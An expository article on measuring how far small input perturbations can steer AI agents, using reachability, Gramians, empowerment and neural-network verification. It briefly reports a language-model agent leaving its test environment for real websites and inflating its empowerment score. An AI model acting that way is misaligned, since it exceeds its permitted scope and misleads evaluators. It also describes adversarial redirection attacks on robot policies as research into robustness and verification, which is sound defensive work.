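# Measuring how much of an agent's behavior small input changes can reach

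## What it means for a small input change to reach a behavior

Reachability analysis is the part of control theory that studies which states a system can reach, given where it starts and which inputs it may receive. It plays a large part in model checking, a family of methods from the early 1980s for proving automatically that a digital system meets its requirements. In the 1990s researchers extended it to machines with continuous motion, as Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) recount in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*. More recent work applies the same idea to robots with neural-network controllers and to language models. The reachable set of such an agent is the set of behaviors that someone can bring about by changing its input slightly.

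A large reachable set makes an agent easier to steer, because a legitimate user can get many different behaviors by making small changes to an instruction or setting. It also increases the risk of misuse, because anyone else who can make those changes can get the same behaviors, including harmful ones.

### Policies, behaviors and budgets

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to turn observations into actions. For a robot arm, the observation might be a camera image and a written instruction, and the action might be a gripper movement. For a language model, the observation is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text.

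Most agents act more than once, and each action changes the world that the agent observes next. Control engineers call this cycle a closed loop. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe this loop in robots that take commands in ordinary language. Each time the policy plans its next few movements, it receives the same instruction and a new camera image, which depends on the movements so far. A small change to the instruction therefore alters both what the robot does in a given situation and which situations it meets later. So, the researchers argue, an attacker learns too little by testing an altered instruction on camera images from an ordinary run, rather than on the images the altered instruction itself brings about.

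A trajectory is the full record of states, observations and actions. A readout map, usually written h, turns the trajectory into the behavior of interest. In one example from Puthumanaillam and colleagues, where the instruction is to put a bowl on the stove, the readout map takes the final scene and returns a relation such as "the bowl is on the plate", ignoring how the arm got there. The readout map can be chosen just as freely for language models. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, read out the last few tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, use the length of the text in one experiment and a formality score between 0 and 1, computed by a second neural network, in another.

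The last thing to specify is the perturbation budget, the limit on how far the input may change. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) model changes to sensor input. When the world is in state s, the policy receives a false reading from a set B(s) of allowed readings, while the world continues from the true state. Their example is a car that plans a route into a wall because its GPS position is slightly wrong. *RAT* (2024), a method for imposing chosen behaviors on trained agents, takes B(s) to be every reading within a distance ε of the true one and calls ε the attack budget. Changes to text are measured in other units, such as the number of characters edited or tokens added. These units can't be converted into one another, so how much of an agent's behavior a three-letter edit can reach has to be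 measured separately from how much a five-centimeter sensor error can reach.

The change to the input has to be limited. Zhang and colleagues point out that the problem can become trivial if the false reading can be anything, because an attacker can then make the policy act in one state as it would in any other.

With a start s₀ and a budget e fixed, the reachable set is

R(s₀, e) = { h(ξ) : ξ is a trajectory from s₀ that results from some input change of size at most e }.

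A behavior is reachable if at least one change within the budget produces it, even if that change is hard to find and few or no others would work. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so raising the budget can add behaviors to the reachable set but never remove any.

Robustness usually refers to how badly an agent can be made to perform, which is different from how much of its behavior small input changes can reach. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, give the example of an attacker who wants a self-driving car to slow down at a particular crossing and cause a jam there. The car does not crash, and its score may barely drop. A worst-case score would not reveal this possibility, but a list of reachable behaviors would, provided that it includes "slows down at the crossing".

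### A robot on a line

A robot on a straight track has a sensor for its own position. It goes left if the reading is below −1, goes right if the reading is above 1, and otherwise stays where it is. Its true position is 0.7. The reading may be off by at most e in either direction, so e is the budget. The readout map returns the robot's next action.

With e = 0.2 the reading lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the robot stays whatever the error. Going right takes a reading above 1, hence an error of more than 0.3. Going left takes a reading below −1, hence an error of more than 1.7. Coverage is the share of the listed behaviors that lies in the reachable set. Here it is 1 of 3 for budgets up to 0.3, 2 of 3 from there up to 1.7, and 3 of 3 beyond. It moves in jumps, and between the jumps a larger budget gains nothing. (Where behaviors form a continuum instead of a short list, control theory has other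 measures of size, such as volume.)

Which behaviors the robot can reach depends as much on where it starts as on the budget e. A robot at 0 is one unit from both thresholds, so no new behavior is reachable up to e = 1, and then left and right become reachable together.

| Largest reading error | Reachable from 0.7 | Reachable from 0 | Reachable from every start between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
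| 0.2 | stay | stay | stay |
| 0.5 | stay, right | stay | stay |
| 1.2 | stay, right | left, stay, right | stay |
| 1.8 | left, stay, right | left, stay, right | stay |

The robot at 0.7 is easier to influence than the robot at 0 when the budget is 0.5, but harder when the budget is 1.2. A comparison of two situations or two agents at one budget can therefore reverse at another.

The table's last column lists the controllable set, the behaviors reachable from all starts. It can be far smaller than any single reachable set. At e = 1.8, the robot at 0.7 can reach all three behaviors. But a robot at −1 gets readings of at most 0.8 and cannot go right, and a robot at 1 cannot go left. All three behaviors become controllable only when e exceeds 2. If the starts include the whole track, the controllable set is empty at every budget, because a robot far enough to the right goes right whatever the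 error.

In the textbook definition, which Bhargava and colleagues apply to language models, a system is controllable only if every output is reachable from every start. A few difficult starts can therefore make a system uncontrollable. Cheng and colleagues relax the definition by requiring only that a behavior be reachable from a large share of starts, say 90 percent. Suppose the robot's starts are spread evenly between −1 and 1. At e = 1.8, the robot can go right from 90 percent of them and left from 90 percent, so the relaxed controllable set contains all three behaviors, while the strict set contains only "stay".

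Under the relaxed version, the share of starts that can reach every behavior may be smaller than the share that can reach any single one. The tenth of the starts that cannot reach "right" lies at one end of the range and the tenth that cannot reach "left" lies at the other, so only 80 percent of starts can reach all three behaviors. An illustration from Cheng and colleagues allows a wider gap. They imagine four ways of opening a conversation and four sentence lengths, with each length reachable from three of the four openings. All four lengths then count as controllable at a threshold of 75 percent, but if each opening lacks a different length, no opening lets a user get all four.

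Coverage also depends on how finely one divides the behaviors, even for the same robot. If the list has only two entries, "moves" and "stays", coverage from 0.7 with e = 0.5 is complete. If the list instead separates fast from slow movement in each direction, and the robot only ever moves slowly, coverage at the same budget is 2 of 5. No budget can raise it above 3 of 5, because the policy never produces the two fast movements.

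In practice, measuring which values a language model can reach requires grouping nearby values together. There are only countably many prompts, so a model that answers each prompt in one fixed way can produce only countably many formality scores, and it may be unable to produce a score of exactly one third. Cheng and colleagues therefore count a value as reached when the output falls within a chosen tolerance of it. A wide tolerance leads to high coverage. They also warn that a guarantee for one readout map, one distribution of inputs and one distribution of starting points does not carry over to another.

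Coverage also does not measure whether users get the behavior they ask for, which Cheng and colleagues treat separately as calibration. A model that can write at every level of formality, but writes formally when the user asks for slang, has full coverage and poor calibration.

Now suppose the robot acts twice instead of once, moving one unit at a time, with the start at 0.7, e = 0.5 and a new error allowed at each step. The first reading lies between 0.2 and 1.2, so the robot either stays or moves to 1.7. At 1.7 every possible reading is above 1, so it moves right again. After two steps it can be at 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7. A single misreading at the first step is enough for it to reach 2.7, because even accurate readings afterwards would keep it moving right.

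If the error must be the same at both steps, the robot can no longer finish at 1.7, one of the three end positions. To get there, it would have to stay first and then go right from the same place with the same reading, which this policy cannot do. Real threats also differ in whether the error can change between steps. Yamabe and colleagues let the attacker supply a false reading at every time step, while Puthumanaillam and colleagues allow a single altered instruction, fixed before the robot starts.

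### Inner and outer estimates

It is possible to work out the reachable set on paper for the robot on a line, but not for most real systems. Althoff and colleagues note that for many kinds of system, no algorithm can determine in a finite number of steps whether a given state is reachable, even where the equations of motion are very simple. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) treats exact reachable sets as intractable for nonlinear systems under neural-network control. Testing cannot establish the exact set either, because no one can run every scenario. The remaining option is to approximate the set from the inside or the outside.

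A search gives an inner estimate of the set of reachable behaviors. The searcher tries input changes within the budget and lists each behavior that results. Every behavior on the list is certainly reachable, but the list may be incomplete. With the robot at 0.7 and e = 0.5, an error drawn evenly at random makes the robot go right one time in five, and five random tries miss that behavior about a third of the time. With e = 0.31, only errors between 0.30 and 0.31 work, and a hundred random tries miss them about one time in five. A targeted attack, which looks for an input change that produces one behavior chosen in advance, does much better here because it only needs to push the reading upward. The advantage of random sampling is that, with enough samples, it supports a statistical statement about what the list leaves out.

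A proof can show that some behaviors are unreachable. With e = 0.5, the reading cannot fall below 0.2, so the robot cannot go left. The behaviors that the proof does not rule out form an outer estimate, which contains every reachable behavior and perhaps others. Here the outer estimate is "stay" and "right". A modest search finds both, so the two estimates together give the exact answer.

Outer estimates usually include states the system cannot reach, because the calculation has to use simple shapes. For example, an engineer might track the position of the two-step robot from earlier as an interval. After one step the robot is at 0.7 or 1.7, so the engineer records the interval from 0.7 to 1.7. After two steps, the interval runs from 0.7 to 2.7. If the track has a hole at 2.2, the interval contains it, although the robot can never stop there. Goubault and Putot (2019), in *Inner and Outer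 Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*, point out that when an outer estimate touches an unsafe region, the engineer cannot tell a false alarm from a real danger. An inner estimate that also touches the region would show that the danger is real.

They also show that an inner estimate need not come from a search. One of their examples is the function x² − x for x between 2 and 3. At the midpoint, 2.5, its value is 3.75, and its slope over the interval lies between 3 and 5. No input is more than half a unit from the midpoint, so a slope of at most 5 changes the value by at most 2.5, and every output lies between 1.25 and 6.25. A slope of at least 3 means the value changes by at least 1.5 in each direction by the ends of the interval. Because the function is continuous, it must take every value from 2.25 to 5.25. The true range, 2 to 6, contains this inner estimate and lies within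 the outer one.

In symbols, inner ⊆ R(s₀, e) ⊆ outer. Behaviors in the inner estimate are reachable, and those outside the outer estimate are not. A behavior between the two is undecided, because the search may have missed an input that reaches it or the proof may have been too coarse to rule it out. Althoff and colleagues observe that outer estimates are more common in engineering practice, which makes sense where the aim is to certify that something cannot happen.

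The pair of inner and outer estimates is informative only if both concern the same set, which is not always true of published uses of the terms. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) works backward from a target to the starting states that lead there. Its outer sets contain all the starts that may reach the target, while its inner sets contain only starts that must reach it. A start in the gap between them might therefore reach the target in some cases but not others, even if the calculation is exact. Bhargava and colleagues present their two results on prompts as complementary bounds, with a search giving the lower bound and a theorem giving the upper one. But the search runs on complete language models, whereas the theorem covers a single self-attention layer, which combines information from different parts of the input. An output that the theorem rules out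 for one layer may still be reachable for the whole model.

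## How control theory measures the size of a reachable set

Control theory has exact formulas for the size of a reachable set in linear systems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action. Few real agents are linear, but many behave almost linearly under very small changes, and the linear case shows what determines how far a perturbation can move an agent.

Let x be a list of n numbers describing the state, such as positions and speeds. Let u be the action and x′ the state one time step later. Then

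x′ = Ax + Bu,

where the matrix A describes how the state changes by itself and the matrix B how actions change it. A linear policy multiplies the sensor reading by a matrix K, called its gain. If someone adds a perturbation d to the reading, the action becomes u = K(x + d), and substitution gives

x′ = (A + BK)x + BKd.

The gain K appears in both BK, which sets how strongly a sensor error pushes the state, and A + BK, which sets how long the effect lasts. Two policies that run the same machine can therefore differ widely in how far the same sensor errors move it.

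### Two robots with different gains

Take a robot on a straight track that tries to stay at position 0, with x′ = x + u. Its policy moves it back by k times the reading, so u = −k(x + d) and

x′ = (1 − k)x − kd.

A cautious robot with k = 0.5 corrects half of its apparent offset at each step. A reactive robot with k = 1.5 overshoots by half of that offset. With accurate readings, both halve their distance from 0 at every step, but the reactive robot switches sides each time.

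If each sensor reading can be off by at most e, the first error moves the cautious robot by up to 0.5e. Half of that effect remains after the next step, when a new error can add up to another 0.5e. The farthest the errors can move the robot is therefore 0.5e + 0.25e + 0.125e and so on, which tends to e. For the reactive robot, the sum is 1.5e + 0.75e + 0.375e and so on, which tends to 3e. The effect of an error fades at the same rate in both robots, so the reactive robot can be moved farther only because it responds more strongly to each reading, including the error in it.

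An attacker loses this advantage if the error has to stay constant. Under a constant error d, either robot comes to rest only at x = −d, where its reading is zero. To push the reactive robot to 3e, the attacker has to flip the sign of the error at every step, so that each push adds to the swing from the previous one.

For any gain k above 0 and up to 1, the limit is e, but a low gain makes the approach to it slow. At k = 0.01, getting halfway takes 69 steps. Between 1 and 2, the limit is ke/(2 − k), which is 9e at k = 1.8 and grows without bound as k approaches 2. At k = 0, no sensor error can move the robot, but the robot also doesn't return to its place after a gust of wind moves it.

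Adding up absolute responses in this way is the right calculation when an attacker can disturb every step indefinitely. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) use it in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* because they limit the size of each perturbation but not the total over time.

### Energy budgets and the Gramian

Control theory more often limits the total energy of the perturbation, which is the sum of the squared errors over the whole run. If that sum may not exceed e², the robot ends up farthest away when each error is proportional to the effect a unit error at that step has on the final position. The farthest reachable point is then e times the square root of the sum of the squares of these effects. That sum is 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 1/3 for the cautious robot and 2.25 + 0.5625 + … = 3 for the reactive one, so they can reach about 0.58e and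 1.73e.

With several state variables, the sum of squares becomes a matrix. Write M for A + BK and G for BK. The controllability Gramian is

W = GGᵀ + MGGᵀMᵀ + M²GGᵀ(M²)ᵀ + …

The sum is finite if the unperturbed system settles down by itself. If W has an inverse, the least energy that brings the system from rest to a state x is xᵀW⁻¹x. The states within reach of a budget e² are therefore those with xᵀW⁻¹x ≤ e², and they form an ellipsoid. Its volume is

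cₙ eⁿ √det W,

where cₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions (2 for a line, π for a plane). *Definition and Analytical Expression on State Observe Ability for Linear Discrete-time Systems* (2021) gives this formula for systems that move in steps. Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros (2014), in *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks*, print an n-th root of the determinant instead of the square root, which is correct only in two dimensions.

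In a linear system, the starting point shifts the reachable set without changing its size or shape. But for the robot with thresholds at −1 and 1, starting near a threshold put more behaviors within reach.

The ellipsoid also gives inner and outer estimates of the reachable set when each error has its own limit. If a sequence of errors has total energy at most e², no single error in it is larger than e, so the ellipsoid lies inside the reachable set for the per-step limit. If m sensor values are each off by at most e for T steps, their errors have total energy at most Tme², so the ellipsoid scaled up by √(Tm) contains that reachable set. This outer estimate becomes very loose over long runs.

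An ellipsoid can have a large volume even if it is narrow in one direction, as long as it is wide enough in others. *Analytical Expression and Deconstruction of the Volume of the Controllability Ellipsoid* (2020) therefore pairs volume with the ellipsoid's smallest radius, which is how far a perturbation can push the system in the hardest direction. Summers and colleagues also consider the trace of W, the sum of its diagonal entries, as a measure of how easily inputs move the system on average.

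Because W depends on K, an engineer can choose a policy by how far it lets outside inputs move the system. Nishimoto, Onishi and colleagues (2026), in *A Controllability Gramain Shaping with LMI Constraints under Bures–Wasserstein Distance*, do this for a robot that guides blind people along a path while the user pulls on a handle. The user's pull is a welcome input, and it enters through a fixed matrix instead of BK. To let the user move the robot easily forward but not sideways, they look for a gain whose Gramian has an entry of 1 for movement along the path and at most 0.001 for movement across it. Distance scales with the square root of these entries, so the same effort moves the robot at most about 3 percent as far sideways as forward. In simulation, a user pulling forward brought the robot to its goal in 15.4 seconds, compared with 35.8 seconds when no one pulled, and the robot stayed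 close to the path.

### Directions that no perturbation reaches

Suppose a blimp has motors for horizontal and vertical movement, but its policy uses only the horizontal position reading. Buoyancy brings it back to its normal height, closing a tenth of the gap at each step. With k = 0.5 for the horizontal direction,

M = [0.5, 0; 0, 0.9] and G = [−0.5, 0; 0, 0],

where semicolons separate the rows. False readings can move the blimp sideways but never up or down. An altimeter error has no effect because the policy does not use the altimeter.

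The general check is a rank test that goes back to work by Rudolf Kalman around 1960. It counts the independent directions among the columns of G, MG, M²G and so on up to Mⁿ⁻¹G, taken together. If there are n, perturbations can move the state in every direction. The blimp has n = 2 but only one independent direction, so the ellipsoid is a line segment with zero volume. The usual form of the test, with B and A in place of G and M, finds two directions, since the motors could take the blimp anywhere. Testing only the machine would therefore miss the protection that this policy provides.

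Leaving out a sensor does not always protect the variable it measures. Suppose air rises on one side of the blimp's station and sinks on the other, so that each step adds a tenth of the blimp's horizontal offset to its height. A false horizontal reading moves the blimp sideways, and one step later the air changes its height. The column for this two-step route appears in MG and raises the rank to 2.

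The rank would still be 2 if the air added only a millionth of the offset, because a rank test shows only whether the input can move the state in a given direction. The Gramian also shows how far a given amount of input energy can move it. Summers and colleagues use Gramians partly because yes-or-no measures of controllability can mislead in large networks.

If only some features of the final state matter, the readout map can be a matrix C, and CWCᵀ replaces W. *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention* (2025) uses this kind of output Gramian, whose determinant measures the volume of reachable outputs. For the blimp in still air, the reachable horizontal positions form a set of positive length, although the full reachable set has zero area.

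### Neural policies and the Jacobian

A neural network has no single gain, but near any one reading it has an approximate one. This is its Jacobian J, the table of derivatives that shows how much each part of the action changes when each input changes slightly. If the world's own response is smooth, small deviations δ from the unperturbed run follow

δ′ ≈ (A + BJ)δ + BJd,

where A, B and J can now differ from step to step. Multiplying these effects through the run gives one large matrix F that turns the whole sequence of perturbations into a change in the final state. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, build such a matrix by the chain rule for an agent's own actions, and false readings only require the extra factor J.

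The reachable set for an energy budget of e² is again approximately an ellipsoid. Its half-axes have lengths equal to e times the singular values of F, the factors by which F stretches inputs in different directions. FFᵀ replaces the Gramian. Tiomkin and colleagues consider the calculation easy for matrices with up to a few hundred dimensions.

Singular values also explain why random noise can make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose a policy turns an image of 10,000 gray pixels into seven joint commands. Its Jacobian has at most seven nonzero singular values, so to a first approximation, at most seven of the 10,000 independent directions in which the image can change affect the action. A random change has only about 3 percent of its length in those seven directions, while a targeted attack can lie entirely within them.

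All of this holds only for small changes, and the Jacobian doesn't show how small they must be. The threshold robot from earlier has a derivative of zero at 0.7, so the local calculation predicts that no error of any size will change its action, but an error slightly above 0.3 makes it go right. Policies with rounded outputs or switching rules have the same problem. For such policies, Wang and colleagues bound the actions over a whole range of readings instead of using derivatives.

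Saturation can cause errors in the other direction. Suppose a policy multiplies its reading by −10, but the motor's force is limited to 1 in either direction. At a reading of zero, the Jacobian predicts that a reading error of 0.5 changes the force by 5, but the real change is 1. At a reading of 0.4, the motor is already at its limit, so the Jacobian predicts no change, yet an error of −0.5 reverses the force.

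Long runs are also difficult because tiny perturbations can grow large. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how fast nearby trajectories separate in simulated robots controlled by trained neural policies. In the walking and running tasks, small changes in state made trajectories diverge exponentially. If a deviation doubles every ten steps, an initial deviation of 0.001 reaches 1 after about a hundred steps, and a linear approximation may be useless by then. Halving the initial deviation keeps the approximation useful for only ten more steps.

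### Empowerment counts outcomes in bits

Volumes and radii require behaviors that vary continuously, and the ellipsoid leaves out randomness. Information theory offers a measure with neither limitation. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it in *Empowerment* as a general measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. They rejected counting the available actions because different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results.

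Instead they treat the world as a communication channel. The agent picks a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, and someone who sees only the later sensor state S tries to infer the choice. The mutual information I(Aⁿ; S) is the average number of bits that S reveals about the choice. Empowerment is the highest value that any way of choosing can achieve:

empowerment = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S).

This maximum is the channel's capacity. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that in a world without randomness, it equals log₂ of the number of reachable sensor states. On an open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put has 3,125 possible sequences of five actions. They lead to only 61 different squares, so its empowerment is about 5.9 bits.

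To measure how far someone else can influence an agent, we can replace the action with the perturbation and the sensor state with the agent's behavior. Klyubin and colleagues allow the output to be any function of later events, so we can use a readout map without changing their definition.

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) study this reversed channel in a general form. They define an agent's plasticity as how much its observations can influence its actions, and prove that it equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. Plasticity and the agent's own empowerment together make up all the information that the agent and environment exchange, so there can be a tradeoff between them. Abel and colleagues also suggest that a system is an agent only if both are above zero, which would rule out the robot with k = 0. In their setup the environment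 can send any observation, so studying small changes requires restricting the channel to perturbations within a budget.

Randomness lowers the capacity even when every behavior remains reachable. Suppose an attacker can choose between two false readings. If one always makes the robot go left and the other always makes it go right, the attacker has 1 bit of influence. If each reading has its intended effect nine times in ten and the opposite effect otherwise, the influence falls to 0.53 bits. If the robot goes left half the time after either reading, the attacker has no influence, although both behaviors still occur.

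In linear systems with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, the Gramian W determines the capacity in bits. If an observer reads the robot's final position with a standard error of ν and the attacker's average energy is e², the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + We²/ν²). With ν a tenth of e, that is about 2.6 bits for the cautious robot and 4.1 for the reactive one. With more dimensions, the attacker divides the energy among directions by a procedure called water-filling, which favors the directions with the strongest response and may give none to the weakest. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as the largest volume of final states that any choice of inputs can achieve.

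Volume and capacity can still differ when noise enters during the run. In an unstable system, a small push grows without limit, and so does the reachable volume. But random disturbances grow at the same rate and obscure the attacker's signal. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) finds a finite capacity in such systems, even over unlimited time.

Exact calculation takes a lot of computation outside the linear case. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that each added step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of actions. With ten possible perturbations per step, there are 10²⁰ sequences over twenty steps. Most work assumes that the sender fixes the whole sequence in advance. Salge and colleagues cite an example in which feedback raises empowerment, which suggests that an attacker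 who watches a noisy robot and adjusts could have more influence than one who doesn't.

### Estimates for language-model agents

Counting outcomes is especially hard when states are text, because many sentences can describe the same situation. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, convert the text into vectors so that similar descriptions are close together. They then use recorded runs to train one function to score how well a later observation matches the current observation and action, and another to score how well it matches the current observation alone. The average difference between the two scores estimates how many bits of information the action adds about the later observation.

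The researchers estimate "effective" empowerment, which uses the actions the agent actually chooses instead of the best possible mix, so it cannot exceed the capacity of the same channel. In two text games where the true value can be computed, a grid puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, the estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. When the researchers reworded the descriptions in the grid puzzle, their method had a typical error of 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for direct counting.

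Agents with more influence usually did better at their tasks. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid puzzle and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. In a web-browsing test, empowerment rose with reward on three of four kinds of site. It was also higher when an agent gained access to more of its environment. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored slightly below zero. Negative scores are possible only because the method is approximate.

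The failures matter more for measuring reachable behavior. On one set of tasks, a model left the test environment for real websites in 40 percent of its runs, which raised its score. In a customer-service test where every model did very badly, the smaller models made up invalid tool calls, and the estimator counted the resulting variety of error messages as influence.

Song and colleagues measure the agent's influence on its surroundings. To measure an outsider's influence on the agent, one could record input changes in place of actions and the agent's behavior in place of later observations. This version would probably have the same weakness. An agent that answered each small edit with a different error message could score high, although the person making the edits would gain nothing useful. A readout map that puts all error messages into one category would remove much of this inflation.

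### Volume, count, coverage and bits

The four summaries are easiest to compare on a single example. If each reading is off by at most e, the cautious robot can reach positions from −e to e, and the reactive one can reach positions from −3e to 3e. Suppose there is no noise, and a track from −4e to 4e is divided into cells e/2 wide, which are the behaviors of interest.

| Summary | Cautious robot (k = 0.5) | Reactive robot (k = 1.5) | What it depends on |
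|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (here, length) | 2e | 6e | units of measurement |
| Count of cells | 4 | 12 | cell width |
| Coverage | 25% | 75% | which cells are on the list |
| Bits | 2 | 3.6 | cell width, and noise if there is any |

Narrower cells would raise the count and the bits for both robots but leave coverage at 25 and 75 percent. A longer list of cells would lower coverage but leave the count and the bits unchanged. For example, if the track ran from −100e to 100e, coverage would drop to 1 and 3 percent. In both cases, the robots would still differ by log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6.

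In two dimensions, the summaries can rank the same sets differently by size. A strip 100 meters long and 1 centimeter wide has the same area as a square 1 meter on a side. On a grid of 10-centimeter cells, the square fills 100 cells while the strip can pass through 1,000, which makes the strip more than 3 bits larger. By smallest radius, however, the square is a hundred times larger.

Volume cannot measure the size of a reachable set for language models that answer each prompt in one fixed way, because their set of possible scores is countable and so has zero volume. Cheng and colleagues point out that when a method returns a continuous region, the region is so much larger than the set of scores the model can produce that it is uninformative. They count bins instead. A formality scale from 0 to 1 with a tolerance of 0.05 has 20 bins, and two such scales measured together have 400.

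Bits also give little weight to rare outcomes. If a perturbation makes a robot arm strike a person once in a thousand runs and otherwise changes nothing, the attacker's influence is well under a thousandth of a bit. A count or coverage figure would include the strike as one full behavior, if the list has an entry for it.

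## Proving which behaviors small changes cannot reach

Neural-network verifiers can prove that no input change within a set range will bring about some behavior. A Jacobian cannot prove this for somewhat larger changes, because it only shows how far very small ones can move an agent. A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a description of an output, then tries either to prove that no allowed input gives that output or to find one that does. If it runs out of time first, the behavior stays undecided.

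When an agent has only a few possible behaviors, a verifier can determine exactly which ones small input changes can reach. The networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, take five numbers describing an encounter and choose among five turn advisories. Given a limit on the sensor error in one encounter, running one verifier query per advisory would show exactly which advisories a false reading can cause, provided the verifier resolves all five queries.

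### Bounding a single action

The simplest method, interval propagation, computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the network, one layer at a time. A layer first computes weighted sums Wx + b of its inputs x. If the inputs deviate from their midpoints c by at most r, the sums deviate from their midpoints Wc + b by at most |W|r, where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. Many networks then apply the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. The method applies this function to both ends of each interval.

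When the robot is at 0.7 and its reading x may be off by 0.5, x lies between 0.2 and 1.2. In this example, a small network sets the robot's speed to relu(x − 0.5) − relu(x − 1). Here x − 0.5 lies in [−0.3, 0.7] and x − 1 lies in [−0.8, 0.2], and ReLU turns these intervals into [0, 0.7] and [0, 0.2]. Subtracting the second interval from the first bounds the speed between −0.2 and 0.7. The speed can actually only lie between 0 and 0.5, so the bound includes leftward movement that no reading can cause.

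The function f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x) shows why interval propagation can give bounds that are too wide. The function is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1, each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval propagation gives the bound [−1, 1]. It treats the two terms as if they could vary independently, although both depend on the same x. Splitting the range of x in half and bounding each half separately shrinks the bound to [−0.5, 0.5], and using n equal pieces shrinks it to [−1/n, 1/n]. This works well for one input, but a small color image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

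Linear relaxation bounds each neuron by linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. For x between 0 and 1, relu(x) is x, so f is x − x and its bound is exactly 0. The method loses precision only where a neuron's range includes zero, because ReLU bends at zero. For x between −1 and 1, relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least αx, for any slope α from 0 to 1. With α = 0, the bound on f is [−1, 1], no better than before. With α = ½, the terms in x cancel and the bound is [−½, ½], the tightest that any slope gives. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026, tightens such bounds by gradient ascent.

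Other verifiers use zonotopes. A zonotope is a midpoint plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient between −1 and 1. Neurons that depend on the same input share coefficients, so their common part cancels when the network subtracts one from the other. Each neuron whose range includes zero adds one new coefficient for its approximation error. For x between −1 and 1, relu(x) becomes x/2 + ¼ ± ¼, which again bounds f by [−½, ½].

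A verifier can remove the remaining excess by splitting the problem at the bend. If x is negative, both terms of f are 0, and if x is positive, both equal x, so f is exactly 0. Branch-and-bound repeats this step. It computes a bound, stops if the bound excludes the behavior, and otherwise splits the range of an input or a neuron and bounds each part. Most verifiers also run an attack, since finding one input that produces the behavior ends the search.

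### Why exact answers can take so long

Splitting eventually gives an exact answer, because a ReLU network is linear once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed. But each split can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues, who introduced the early verifier Reluplex, showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard. If a method could solve every case of it in polynomial time, every problem whose solutions are easy to check could also be solved in polynomial time. They proved this by converting logic puzzles into networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems built this way.

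The puzzle, called 3-SAT, has variables that are true or false and a list of clauses. Each clause names three conditions, such as "x₁ is true" or "x₄ is false", and at least one of them must hold. To encode the puzzle, give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true. For each clause, let s be the sum of its three terms, which are xᵢ for "true" and 1 − xᵢ for "false". When all inputs are 0 or 1, relu(1 − s) is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. The output

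y₁ = 1 − Σ relu(1 − s)

then equals 1 only if every clause holds. To exclude values such as one half, a second output

y₂ = Σ (xᵢ − relu(2xᵢ − 1))

is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. Some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 if and only if the puzzle has a solution. So deciding whether a single behavior is reachable can be this hard even for one action of a network with one hidden layer.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many questions are easier in practice. The 2026 competition included 100 of these puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, and four of the thirteen verifiers solved all of them.

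### Network size and time in the verification competitions

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The competition has run every year since 2020. The developers of α,β-CROWN had added a technique that could cut its running time by more than half when checking the stability of neural controllers.

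In 2026 the main track had 3,373 questions, and α,β-CROWN settled 94 percent of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 examples. Nearly a third of the questions concern very small text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN settled 91 percent of the rest. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 questions settled. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Time limit per question | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
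|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

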